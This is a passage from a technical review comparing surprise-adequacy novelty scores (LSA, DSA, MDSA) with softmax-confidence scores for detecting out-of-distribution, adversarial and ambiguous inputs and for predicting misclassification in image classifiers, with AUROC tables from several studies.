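If the distance and the softmax output carry different information, combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi tried this by feeding the distances from several layers and the score from ODIN, a detector based on the maximum softmax probability, into a logistic regression that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. ODIN divides the logits by a constant, which can be as large as 1,000, before applying the softmax. It also changes each input slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, because familiar inputs tend to respond more strongly to such a change.

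The regression needs examples of unfamiliar inputs, so the harder test is on a kind it has not seen. Here are the AUROCs for detecting TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, after fitting on SVHN:

| Network and training set | ODIN | Label-free distance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 92.9% | 98.8% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 68.2% | 74.1% | 86.3% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 96.4% |
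| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 57.0% | 85.1% | 70.0% |

The first three gains are large and would be hard to explain if the distance were only a noisy copy of confidence. In the last row, adding ODIN made the detector worse. In one case where the combination was fitted on adversarial examples, with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for SVHN fell from 88.4% with the distance alone to 34.7% with both. Attacks manipulate the softmax output directly, so a regression fitted on them can learn a misleading rule about confidence.

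### Which surprise scores this covers

These experiments are the strongest evidence that some novelty scores measure something other than confidence. It applies most directly, among the surprise scores, to MDSA, which differs from the distance tested here mainly by fitting a separate covariance matrix to each class.

It applies much less to DSA. Both distances in the DSA ratio are Euclidean, so a shift of 1 unit counts equally in every direction. The nine directions with the largest variance, which are the ones that separate the classes, therefore dominate both distances. Kamoi and Kobayashi measured Euclidean distance from the mean, not DSA, so the 89.33% is only a rough guide to how DSA would perform.

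LSA behaves like Euclidean distance if its kernels have the same width in every direction, and more like Mahalanobis distance if they follow the spread of the training traces. Leaving out neurons whose activation hardly varies may discard some of the most useful directions. However, a neuron is not the same as a principal component, and none of these studies measured how much is lost.

Other researchers have got much worse results from Mahalanobis distance on similar networks. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, but the distance had an AUROC of only 60.7%, against 85.9% for maximum softmax probability. That network was less accurate (87.1%), which may partly explain the lower score. Yang and colleagues report an average of 74.5% for the distance over five networks, below the 79.2% for maximum probability. Scaling every trace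 to length 1 before computing the distance raised its average to 83.6%, so the weak results are probably due in part to the covariance matrix describing the unscaled traces poorly.

The type of training matters too. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested networks that learn to compare examples by distance instead of through a softmax layer. On one pair of handwritten-character datasets, Euclidean distance beat Mahalanobis distance for these networks (84.7% versus 80.3% in one case). For an ordinary classifier, Euclidean distance did worse than chance on the same pair. They concluded that their finding depends on a property of ordinary classifiers and may not hold for other architectures.

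### Low variance is not the same as being ignored

How much activations vary along a direction does not determine how much that direction affects the model's output. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, therefore split the trace according to the classifier's weights. They applied singular value decomposition to the weight matrix W, which sorts the directions in activation space by how strongly a step along each changes the logits. They put the most influential directions in one part and the rest in another, choosing the cut so that the two parts of a training trace have about the same length on average.

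They then applied the same novelty score to each part, which is based on the angle between a trace and the most similar training traces. The network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The "near" inputs resemble the ImageNet classes, and the "far" inputs, such as close-ups of textures, differ more from them.

| Score | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, part the classifier uses | 70.2% | 76.3% |
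| Novelty, whole trace | 71.8% | 87.8% |
| Novelty, part the classifier mostly ignores | 67.5% | 92.7% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0% | 85.2% |

For far inputs, the ignored part works best alone, and adding the rest of the trace makes detection worse. For near inputs, softmax confidence beats all three versions of the novelty score. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that training pulls even unfamiliar inputs towards the directions of the known classes, but that this pull does not affect the ignored directions, which behave like the features of a randomly initialised network. But the pattern depends on the network. On MobileNetV2, a smaller image classifier, the ignored part averaged 76.2% over four far datasets, below the 78.4% for maximum probability, and did well only on textures.

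They also checked whether the ignored directions are simply the low-variance ones. One direction in activation space raises all the logits equally, so it has no effect on the softmax output. In their ResNet-50, it lined up most closely with the direction of highest variance, so a split by variance wrongly groups it with the directions that affect the output. Scoring only the low-variance directions gave an AUROC of 71.6% for far inputs, and adding this one direction raised it to 90.6%. The largest variation in a trace can therefore have no effect on the softmax output and still carry a lot of information about unfamiliar inputs.

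Evidence from medical images gives more support to weighting by variance. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) trained a small network to compress and reconstruct the traces of familiar images, and used the reconstruction error as a sign of novelty. Over five tests, the average AUROC was 81.6% when they measured the error by its plain length and 86.0% when they used Mahalanobis distance. On microscope images of cells, unfamiliar inputs had larger errors than familiar ones, and the ratio between the two was 1.64 times as high in the low-variance directions as in the others. Maximum softmax probability averaged only 55.8%, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the softmax came from a linear layer added on top of a general-purpose image model.

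Li and colleagues report a contrasting result in their 2025 critique of out-of-distribution detectors. Using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix, which turns it into Euclidean distance. At each step, the Gaussian model fitted the familiar data less well, but detection improved. Their unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs of objects outside the 1,000 training classes. These images are much closer to the training data than house numbers are to CIFAR-10, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. But they do mean that low-variance directions are not reliable for detecting every kind of novelty.

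### Scoring the two parts separately

Yang and colleagues built a detector, CORE, around a similar split. It divides the trace into a part along the weight vector of the predicted class and a perpendicular remainder. They found that the remainders of training inputs in the same class tend to point in a common direction. Their novelty score is the cosine of the angle between an input's remainder and the average remainder for its predicted class. Their confidence score is the energy, log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is high when the logits are high. CORE puts both scores on the same scale and adds them.

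They tested it on five networks, each with eight out-of-distribution datasets:

| Network and training set | Confidence only | Remainder only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 75.3% | 82.1% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 79.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
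| Average | 80.6% | 81.3% | 84.9% |

The sum outperformed both of its parts on every network. It also had the highest average of the 17 methods compared and came first on all three ImageNet networks. A method that adds two kinds of distance did better on the CIFAR-100 networks (87.7% on the ResNet-18), but its score fell to 71.2% on ViT-B.

The two columns do not cleanly separate confidence from novelty. The remainder still affects the logits of the other classes, so part of its signal may be confidence. The energy also rises when all the logits rise by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax. The ignored part in the experiment by Zöngür and colleagues comes closer to having no information about confidence.

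CORE's advantage also shrinks or disappears when the unfamiliar images closely resemble the training data. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, adding the remainder lowered the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 from 79.2% to 77.4%. Yang and colleagues explain that the remainders of such images point in much the same directions as those of familiar images, and they expect any score based on class membership to have this problem.

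In the benchmark, reducing the training set also made a nearest-neighbour score much less accurate, which matters for DSA. On ViT-B, the distance to nearby training traces detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 77.8% when the detector had the full training set. With about 13 training images per class, the AUROC fell to 44.8%, which is worse than chance. CORE changed by less than one point, because an average direction takes far fewer examples to estimate. Thinning out the training set to speed up DSA may therefore change its results as well as its running time, though DSA itself was not tested here.

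### Atypical traces and inputs from elsewhere

Li and colleagues doubt that any of these methods detect out-of-distribution inputs. Whether an input came from outside the training distribution depends on how probable its activation trace is under both that distribution and the other source, and the training data provide information about only the first.

They illustrate this with two one-dimensional bell curves of standard deviation 1, with familiar inputs centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2. A score based on the density of the familiar data, such as LSA, rates 2 and −2 as equally novel. But if familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, an input at 2 is about seven times as likely to be unfamiliar as familiar, while an input at −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar. Even a perfect estimate of the familiar data's density would give both values the same score.

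They identify two ways distance scores fail in practice. The first is feature overlap, as in their example of the dogs and cats. To estimate how often this happens, they trained a linear classifier to separate the traces of familiar and unfamiliar images, using labelled examples of both. No real detector has these labels, so they treat the classifier's remaining errors as the minimum for any score computed from those traces. Strictly, this minimum applies only to linear separation, and a more flexible classifier might do better. Even for the largest model they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, these errors lowered AUROC on ImageNet-OOD by more than 5 points.

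The other failure occurs when useful features exist but irrelevant ones obscure them. Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis on familiar and unfamiliar traces together and kept between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average across four ImageNet networks. But the directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for textures and for photographs of plants and animals. So the signal is often in the trace, but its location depends on the unfamiliar inputs, which a tester usually does not have in advance.

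Confidence scores also fail on some images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one correct label, which lowers the network's confidence even though the images are familiar. Confidence separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. It also did no better than chance at detecting pictures of striped textures, because the network's confidence was as high on them as on ordinary photographs.

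Combining a novelty score with a confidence score covered both kinds of failure for Kamoi and Kobayashi and for CORE. When Li and colleagues added Mahalanobis distance to maximum softmax probability, they found an improvement on textures for some models but no clear advantage on the other two datasets. Kamoi and Kobayashi used distances from several layers and a regression fitted on examples of unfamiliar inputs, and CORE uses a different novelty score. The benefit of combining seems to depend a good deal on how the novelty score is computed and how the scores are combined.

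The objection about the wrong question is less damaging for testing a classifier than for building a detector, because a tester mostly wants to find errors. A scan from a new hospital that the network classifies correctly is out-of-distribution but not an error, so a low novelty score does no harm. The first failure is more serious. When the network's features cannot distinguish a dog from a cat, the dog gets the wrong label with high confidence and a low novelty score.

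### What tighter classes do to the distance

Distance scores depend on the shape of the class clusters, so training that changes the clusters should change the scores. Ray tested this with CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each trace towards the mean of its class. With CenterLoss, the clusters became much tighter relative to the gaps between them and accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.4%, but average AUROC over three out-of-distribution datasets fell from 94.8% to 93.7%.

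This is weak evidence for the paper's claim that CenterLoss hurts detection. The comparison used a single random seed. When Ray retrained the version with CenterLoss on five seeds, its average AUROC ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, so the difference of about 1 point is within the ordinary variation between runs. The score also came from a small network that combined Mahalanobis distance, similarity to the class means and softmax entropy, after training on some SVHN images as examples of unfamiliar inputs. The drop could have come from any of these.

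There are theoretical reasons to expect an effect, but they conflict. In the limit known as neural collapse, every trace of a class shrinks to one point and the class means spread out evenly, so any movement away from those points would stand out. However, Ray suggests that very tight clusters make the covariance matrix hard to estimate, and Mahalanobis distance divides by the small variances of those clusters.

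Tighter classes may also make novelty more like confidence. *MahaVar* relies on the fact that under neural collapse a familiar input is close to one class mean and far from the others, so its distances to the means vary a lot. An unfamiliar input halfway between the classes is about equally far from every mean, but a confidence score would flag that input too. Yang and colleagues point out that the class-specific remainder CORE uses exists only because real networks do not fully collapse. They found that remainders matched the class average better for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, by about 0.05 in cosine similarity for the two CIFAR-100 networks and by 0.27 and 0.33 for ViT-B and Swin-B. The remainder alone did worse than confidence only on the two CIFAR-100 networks.

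## Experiments with adversarial, ambiguous and out-of-distribution inputs

Splitting the activation space shows where a novelty signal lies but not why a particular input is hard. Researchers can control the reason by making hard inputs themselves. They can alter an image so that the network misclassifies it, blend images from two classes, or give a digit classifier pictures of clothing.

### Adversarial images

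In 2018 Kim and colleagues first sorted the unaltered MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images by surprise and measured accuracy as they added images to the set, once from least to most surprising and once in reverse. Accuracy fell as they included more surprising images. In 2023 Kim and colleagues found the same on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

They also looked at synthetic road scenes for networks that predict a steering angle, which have no softmax confidence to compare with the surprise score. Scenes with higher surprise were generally harder for people to make out. But some of the highly surprising scenes in the 2023 study were barely distorted and had a brownish tinge that was rare in the training data, so the score seems to have reflected rarity rather than difficulty in those cases.

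The adversarial results are the best known. Kim and colleagues applied five standard attacks (FGSM, BIM-A, BIM-B, JSMA and C&W) to all 10,000 test images of each dataset. For each attack they fitted a logistic regression to the surprise values of 1,000 original and 1,000 altered images, then tested it on the other 18,000. Using DSA over all neurons, they got these AUROCs:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
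|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.34% | 76.81% |
| BIM-A | 99.38% | 72.93% |
| BIM-B | 96.97% | 71.66% |
| JSMA | 97.10% | 88.96% |
| C&W | 99.04% | 92.84% |

Altered images do have unusual activation traces, especially on MNIST. But we can't tell from these experiments whether DSA adds anything to confidence, because Kim and colleagues did not compute a confidence score for the same images in 2018 or 2023.

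Comparing the novelty scores with softmax confidence would have been easy, because the softmax output was available for every image. Depending on the attack, the two networks misclassified between 81% and 100% of the altered images, while the MNIST network misclassified fewer than 1% of the originals. On MNIST, separating altered from original images was therefore almost the same task as finding errors. A confidence score might also have done well, since many attacks stop just after the prediction flips, when confidence is often still low.

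### Results depend on the layer

Kim and colleagues tested LSA one layer at a time. LSA separated FGSM images from the originals perfectly in the first layer of the MNIST network and reached 99.48% for C&W. In the last hidden layer, it reached 93.29% for FGSM and only 37.96% for C&W.

An AUROC of 37.96% means that the regression fitted on the sample ranked the remaining images the wrong way round. This can happen when the surprise distributions for C&W images and ordinary test images cross, as they do in the plot that Kim and colleagues print. They explain the result by saying that C&W images were less surprising in that layer than ordinary test images, but that can't be the whole explanation. If C&W images were consistently less surprising, the regression could have learned to treat low surprise as the sign of an attack, and the AUROC would have been above 50%.

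The 2023 study supports this reading. Kim and colleagues trained a new MNIST network and varied how many low-variance neurons they dropped from the last hidden layer before computing LSA. The AUROC for C&W was 64.45% with 111 neurons, 33.64% with 120 and 68.88% with all 128. Reversing the ranking for 120 neurons gives 66.36%, which is between the other two values, so the separation probably hardly changed and only the direction of the fitted rule flipped. LSA in this layer seems to carry weak information about C&W images, and the AUROC alone does not show whether they are more or less surprising than the originals.

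On CIFAR-10 the best layer depended on the attack. These are the 2018 results for three of the layers:

| Score and layer | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSA, first layer | 72.91% | 61.59% | 63.30% | 76.85% | 74.01% |
| LSA, first pooling layer | 93.31% | 61.79% | 78.89% | 82.64% | 73.48% |
| LSA, last hidden layer | 59.28% | 52.66% | 99.60% | 73.26% | 62.15% |
| DSA, first layer | 65.00% | 62.25% | 61.57% | 73.85% | 79.09% |
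| DSA, first pooling layer | 80.22% | 64.89% | 70.94% | 78.96% | 82.03% |
| DSA, last hidden layer | 70.35% | 70.65% | 90.47% | 90.46% | 94.53% |

LSA detected FGSM images best when computed from layers near the input, and BIM-B images best when computed from layers near the output. DSA mostly improved in deeper layers, though not for FGSM. In the larger 2023 study, the last hidden layer gave the best result in only 17 of 57 combinations of network, score and attack.

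The meaning of a good result also depends on the layer. Early layers respond to local patterns such as edges and specks, before the network has combined them into classes. When LSA separates altered digits perfectly in the first layer, it is probably detecting the noise added by the attack, which has little to do with a decision boundary. Such a result is good evidence that the score measures more than confidence, but poor evidence that it would find errors on natural images, which lack this noise.

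Testers usually don't know what kind of hard input to expect, so they can't use these tables to pick a layer for a new test set. The last hidden layer remains a reasonable default, mainly because it is closest to the prediction.

### The surprise scores disagree with each other

In 2023 Kim and colleagues also checked whether LSA, DSA and MDSA rank inputs in the same order. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones:

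| Network | LSA and DSA | LSA and MDSA | DSA and MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| SVHN | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

LSA and MDSA agree fairly well everywhere, as expected, since both measure distance from a distribution of traces. DSA usually agrees with them too, but on CIFAR-10 it ranked inputs almost independently of them. The scores also diverged on adversarial inputs for the same layer. For BIM-B images, LSA and MDSA had AUROCs above 99%, while DSA had 65.61%. For C&W images, LSA and MDSA were at chance, while DSA had 79.88%.

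Treating "surprise" as one quantity is therefore risky. If DSA behaves like a confidence score in one study, the same may not be true of MDSA, or even of DSA on another network. Kim and colleagues recommend MDSA for general use because it is the fastest of the three, but it would have missed the C&W images on CIFAR-10.

The same study found that leaving out some low-variance neurons usually improved results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which suggests that doing so doesn't discard much of the novelty signal. With MDSA on MNIST, keeping 70 of the 128 neurons raised the AUROC for C&W images from 85.85% to 90.07%, but keeping only four lowered it to 32.10%.

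### Retraining on surprising images

In their 2018 paper, Kim and colleagues also claim that retraining improved accuracy against adversarial images by up to 77.5%. They drew 100 of these images at random from the lowest quarter, the lower half, the lower three quarters or all of the surprise range. After training the network on each sample for five more epochs (passes through the data), they measured its accuracy on all the adversarial images. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times.

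The 77.5% is a relative increase. The MNIST network classified 11.65% of FGSM images correctly before retraining, 15.60% after retraining with images from the lowest quarter of DSA values, and 27.69% after retraining with images from the full range. The best version still got nearly three quarters of these images wrong. (The 27.69% is from the results table. The paper's text has 28.69%, which doesn't match a 77.5% increase.)

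Drawing images from the full range of surprise scores gave the best result in 13 of 23 set-ups. But drawing at random from the full range is nearly the same as drawing at random from all the altered images, which doesn't require a surprise score. The experiment suggests that retraining only on unsurprising images is harmful, but it doesn't test whether choosing images by surprise works better than choosing them at random.

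The effect was also smaller in the 2023 tests, where the full range was best in 39 of 66 set-ups but the differences were mostly small. For the new MNIST network, the comparison behind the 77.5% gave 24.57% against 28.86%. On CIFAR-100, retraining lowered accuracy on BIM-A images from 44.36% to between 39% and 42%, whichever range the retraining images came from. Kim and colleagues now say that surprise alone is probably not enough to guide retraining, because an image can be unlike the training data without being the most useful one for retraining.

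### A hundred networks

The 2018 experiments used one trained network per dataset. Networks with the same design and training data still differ because training starts from random weights, so in 2021 Weiss and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with 100 such networks trained on MNIST. They used FGSM images and digits corrupted by changes such as altered contrast or added shapes. As in the original study, the task was to tell modified images from unmodified ones, whether or not the network classified them correctly.

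| Images | Score | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | DSA | 0.971 | 0.008 | 0.023 |
| Adversarial | LSA | 0.924 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| Corrupted | DSA | 0.835 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| Corrupted | LSA | 0.779 | 0.008 | 0.037 |

Kim and colleagues measured 98.45% for DSA and 93.29% for LSA in the last hidden layer for the same attack. The adversarial averages are close to these figures, so the basic result replicates. Corrupted digits were harder to detect.

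LSA varied more between networks. Its AUROC for adversarial images ranged from 0.882 to 0.963 depending on the random starting weights, so a study with one network could report either figure. Differences of a few points between layers or scores in the 2018 tables may therefore be due to chance, but the differences of 30 points or more are much too large to explain this way.

Weiss and colleagues also tested DSA with a sample of the training set that left out the most unusual images, but this did not improve it. A random sample did slightly better on corrupted digits, and with a random third of the training data, DSA lost less than 1% of its ability to detect adversarial digits. MNIST is a clean dataset, though, so there was little noise to remove.

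This replication had no confidence baseline either. Adversarial and corrupted images can be both unfamiliar and close to a decision boundary, so a high AUROC on them does not show which property the score measures.

### How to make an ambiguous image

Ambiguous but familiar images are a much sharper test, and *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* created some. It defines an image as truly ambiguous if more than one class has a real chance of being the correct label. Ambiguity in this sense depends on the image and not on a particular network's decision boundary, which can be in the wrong place.

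Low confidence is a poor way to find ambiguous images. The researchers inspected the 300 MNIST test images with the highest softmax entropy by hand and found only 18 that seemed ambiguous. Some of the rest were not recognisable digits, and others were clear digits that the network classified with low confidence. Selecting images by entropy would also have given confidence scores an unfair advantage in any later comparison.

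They therefore built a generator, AmbiGuess, that does not use the classifier at all. Its main component is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. The method works as follows:

1. Train a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes, say 3 and 8, so that no third class gets in the way.
2. Compress every image to two numbers, which makes it a point in a plane. During training, a second network called the discriminator pushes the two classes into separate round clusters with a gap between them.
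3. Choose points in the gap and decode them into images. These tend to combine features of both classes.
4. Use the discriminator to estimate the probability of each class at that point, which gives a label such as "55% 3, 45% 8". Discard the image if the two probabilities are too far apart (more than 25 percentage points for test images).

To produce varied images, the generator samples more often from regions of the plane where a small step changes the image a lot. The researchers used it to make 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images for each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

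Most of the generated images were ambiguous, as intended. Networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous digits chose the more probable class for only 53% of the ambiguous test digits, but ranked that class in their top two for 98% of them. For clothing, the figures were 51% and 94%. The researchers also checked 300 images from each dataset by eye and found few bad digits. The clothing images look less natural because most pairs of classes have no realistic overlap. An image halfway between a bag and a shoe, for example, looks like one laid over the other.

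The most important choice was to include the 20,000 ambiguous training images in the networks' training set. Because the networks had seen many similar images, the ambiguous test images were not out-of-distribution, although they were hard to classify.

### Four kinds of hard input

The study tested 16 methods on networks of four designs, training each design five times. Besides the ambiguous images, it used adversarial images from four attacks, corrupted images, and invalid images. The invalid images showed clothing for networks trained on digits, and digits for those trained on clothing. AUROC measures how well each score separated all these images from ordinary test images.

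| Inputs | Softmax entropy | LSA | DSA | MDSA | Best of the 16 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ambiguous | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.31 | Softmax entropy and ensembles, 0.97 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.94 | Autoencoder, 0.95 |
| MNIST, corrupted | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.87 | DSA and MDSA, 0.87 |
| MNIST, invalid | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Autoencoder, 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ambiguous | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 | Softmax entropy and Gini, 0.92 |
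| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.86 | MDSA, 0.86 |
| Fashion-MNIST, corrupted | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.83 | DSA, 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST, invalid | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.95 | MDSA, 0.95 |

Maximum probability, margin and Gini were all within 0.02 of entropy in every row. The ensembles average the softmax outputs of 20 networks, so they are confidence scores too. The autoencoder in the last column, which is separate from the image generator, gives a novelty score based on how badly it reconstructs an input's pixels, without using the classifier's activations. It detected clothing among digits almost perfectly but did no better than chance at detecting digits among clothing (0.49), probably because a network that can reconstruct detailed clothing can also reconstruct a simple digit.

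Confidence scores were best at detecting ambiguous images on both datasets, and novelty scores were best at detecting the other three kinds of input. DSA and MDSA clearly outperformed entropy on those three. LSA did not on MNIST, where its AUROCs for them were 0.01 to 0.05 lower than entropy's. LSA and entropy still measure different things, since entropy's AUROC on ambiguous digits was 0.97 and LSA's was 0.17.

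An AUROC of 0.17 is much worse than random ranking, which would score 0.5. In 83% of pairs of one ambiguous and one ordinary digit, the ordinary digit had the higher LSA. If a tester mixed 10,000 ambiguous digits with 10,000 ordinary ones, the reported accuracies of 53% and 97% imply about 4,700 errors on the ambiguous digits and 300 on the ordinary ones. Ranking the digits from highest to lowest LSA would put most of the ambiguous digits, and with them most of the errors, towards the end of the list.

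The result is a particular problem for DSA, which Kim and colleagues introduced partly to measure closeness to a class boundary. Ambiguous images should be close to a class boundary in any well-trained network, and the high softmax entropy suggests that these images were. Yet their DSA scores were no higher than those of ordinary digits, and on Fashion-MNIST they were clearly lower than those of ordinary clothing.

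### One quantity or two

On MNIST, MDSA beat confidence on invalid images by 0.19. Novelty scores also rated the least confident images as the least novel. Neither result would occur if novelty were only a noisier measurement of confidence, which would do somewhat worse than confidence on every kind of input. Explaining these results requires at least two quantities, and ambiguity and atypicality fit them well.

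Uncertainty and novelty are not fully separate, though. Softmax entropy did better than chance on all four kinds of input, including clothing shown to a digit classifier (0.79). This agrees with Pearce and colleagues' argument that unfamiliar inputs tend to get low-confidence predictions. In these experiments, confidence reflected some atypicality, but the surprise scores did not reflect ambiguity.

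The very low values for ambiguous images may be partly due to how the researchers made them. Generated images made up about a quarter of the combined training set, and they probably resemble each other more than handwritten digits do, because they come from the same kind of autoencoder. If so, their traces would be close together, and LSA gives low values wherever training traces are dense. It is therefore safer to conclude that ambiguity does not raise novelty when the training set contains many similar images than to conclude that ambiguity lowers it.

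Most training sets contain few ambiguous inputs. If only 18 of the 300 MNIST test images with the lowest model confidence look ambiguous, a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is rare as well as ambiguous, so novelty and uncertainty scores may both flag it. The two scores could therefore measure different things and still rank the errors in a standard test set in much the same order.

The researchers also trained networks without the ambiguous images. The top two predictions of these networks included the more probable class for only 64% of the ambiguous test digits, compared with 98% for the networks trained on the mixture. The images were unfamiliar to these networks as well as ambiguous, but the researchers reported results for the 16 methods only on networks trained on the mixture. If LSA and DSA rose well above 0.5 when tested on the networks trained without ambiguous images, familiarity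 would explain most of the gap between the two kinds of score.

An appendix to the preprint gives results for each of the four network designs separately, but the averages are identical to two decimals for every method and every kind of input, and only the standard deviations differ. This looks like a copying error, so it is unclear how far the results hold across designs.

Low novelty scores on ambiguous images are a fault when the tester is looking for errors, but not when choosing images to label for further training. The study recommends giving ambiguous images high priority in the search for errors, because the network gets so many of them wrong. For labelling, it recommends giving them the lowest priority or leaving them out, because more data cannot resolve an image that has two plausible labels. A confidence score would put these images at the top of the list for both purposes, while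 MDSA would put them near the bottom for both.

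## Head-to-head tests at predicting misclassification

Most of the experiments so far measured how well a score detects altered or foreign inputs. A tester who has to pay for labels cares more about which inputs the model gets wrong. Several groups have compared how well novelty and confidence scores predict these errors, using the same networks and test inputs for both. Confidence scores have usually done better, but the margin ranges from almost nothing to more than 30 points, and much of that variation comes from how the researchers set up the comparison.

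### A near tie on handwritten digits

Byun and colleagues trained four digit classifiers on MNIST and tested them on EMNIST, a later extension of MNIST in the same format. They ordered the test digits by softmax entropy, by Monte Carlo dropout and by DSA, and counted how quickly each ordering brought up the errors. Their score is a variant of APFD that gives a perfect ordering 100:

| Network | Accuracy on EMNIST | Softmax entropy | Dropout, 100 passes | DSA, last layer | DSA, last two layers |
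|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.74% | 94.80 | 93.57 | 94.26 | 92.80 |
| B | 89.66% | 91.10 | 91.21 | 90.99 | 87.06 |
| C | 86.14% | 89.30 | 89.35 | 88.98 | 89.26 |
| D | 72.90% | 87.90 | 88.02 | 88.13 | 87.77 |

Entropy and last-layer DSA are never more than 0.54 points apart, and DSA is slightly ahead on network D. Byun and colleagues trained each network only once, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. All the scores are far better than a random order, which would get about 51 on network A and 58 on network D.

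The choice of layer may explain part of the tie. Byun and colleagues took their traces from the end of the network because earlier layers were too large for their hardware. Those last layers feed the prediction, so DSA may well have picked up the same information as the softmax. Adding one more layer lowered DSA's performance on three of the four networks, by almost 4 points on network B.

They also tested two networks that steer a taxiing aircraft by predicting its distance and angle from the centre line. These networks do not output classes, so neither softmax entropy nor DSA applies. Dropout scored 86.16 and 77.56 on the two networks. It gave high priority to pictures of intersections where the centre line was not visible.

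### From almost no correlation to a clear one

Ma and colleagues got a very different result in their April 2019 preprint. They used one network for CIFAR-10 and one for Fashion-MNIST, each 92% to 93% accurate, and computed Kendall's rank correlation between each score and whether the prediction was wrong. The correlations were 0.32 and 0.31 for maximum probability, 0.006 and 0.034 for DSA, and 0.08 and 0.07 for LSA. They suggested that surprise selects diverse inputs that need not lie near the class boundaries.

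The later version of the paper does not support such a strong conclusion. Ma and colleagues extended the comparison to eight networks, and DSA now had a clear correlation with errors on all of them:

| Network | Maximum probability | DSA | LSA | Highest possible without ties | DSA as AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 0.280 | 0.161 | 0.140 | 0.171 | 0.97 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.208 | 0.127 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.96 |
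| MNIST, WLeNet | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.077 | 0.093 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | 0.352 | 0.322 | 0.041 | 0.437 | 0.87 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet | 0.337 | 0.306 | 0.154 | 0.424 | 0.86 |
| Fashion-MNIST, WLeNet | 0.313 | 0.294 | 0.095 | 0.364 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG10 | 0.365 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.384 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, NetInNet | 0.339 | 0.321 | 0.208 | 0.409 | 0.89 |

The last two columns are not in the paper. They follow from the reported accuracies and the definition of Kendall's correlation, which is hard to interpret when errors are rare. If a network gets a share e of its inputs wrong, only 2e(1 − e) of all pairs of inputs contain one error and one correct prediction. When no two inputs have the same score, the correlation works out as

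τ = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(2e(1 − e))

For the MNIST network with 99.57% accuracy, even a perfect ranking could not have a correlation with misclassification above 0.093. DSA's correlation of 0.090, though small, therefore corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99.

Ties complicate the comparison further. Three of the correlations for maximum probability are higher than is possible without ties, probably because the network gave many digits a softmax probability that rounds to exactly 1. Kendall's formula corrects for ties by dividing by a smaller number, which raises the correlation. This favors any score that puts many easy inputs in one large tie.

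The advantage is probably largest for a score that counts how many of 50 dropout passes agree on the class, since all 50 will agree on most easy inputs. This score had the highest correlation on five of the eight networks, and maximum probability had the highest on the other three.

Ma and colleagues describe uncertainty as three times as strong as surprise adequacy in their abstract, but "up to 3 times" as strong in their results section. For DSA, the ratio reaches three on only one network, and only with the dropout agreement score. Maximum probability had 1.1 to 1.75 times the correlation of DSA, and on average about 1.2 times. It had 2.2 times the average correlation of LSA, so the abstract's claim is closer to the truth for LSA.

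### Why the preprint found so little

Converting the preprint's DSA correlations to AUROC gives about 0.51 for CIFAR-10 and 0.55 for Fashion-MNIST, both close to chance. The same conversion gives about 0.92 on both datasets for maximum probability. The choice of metric therefore cannot explain the preprint's result.

The different DSA denominator printed in the preprint is also an unlikely explanation. That version depends more directly on the class boundary, so if anything it should have made DSA better at finding errors.

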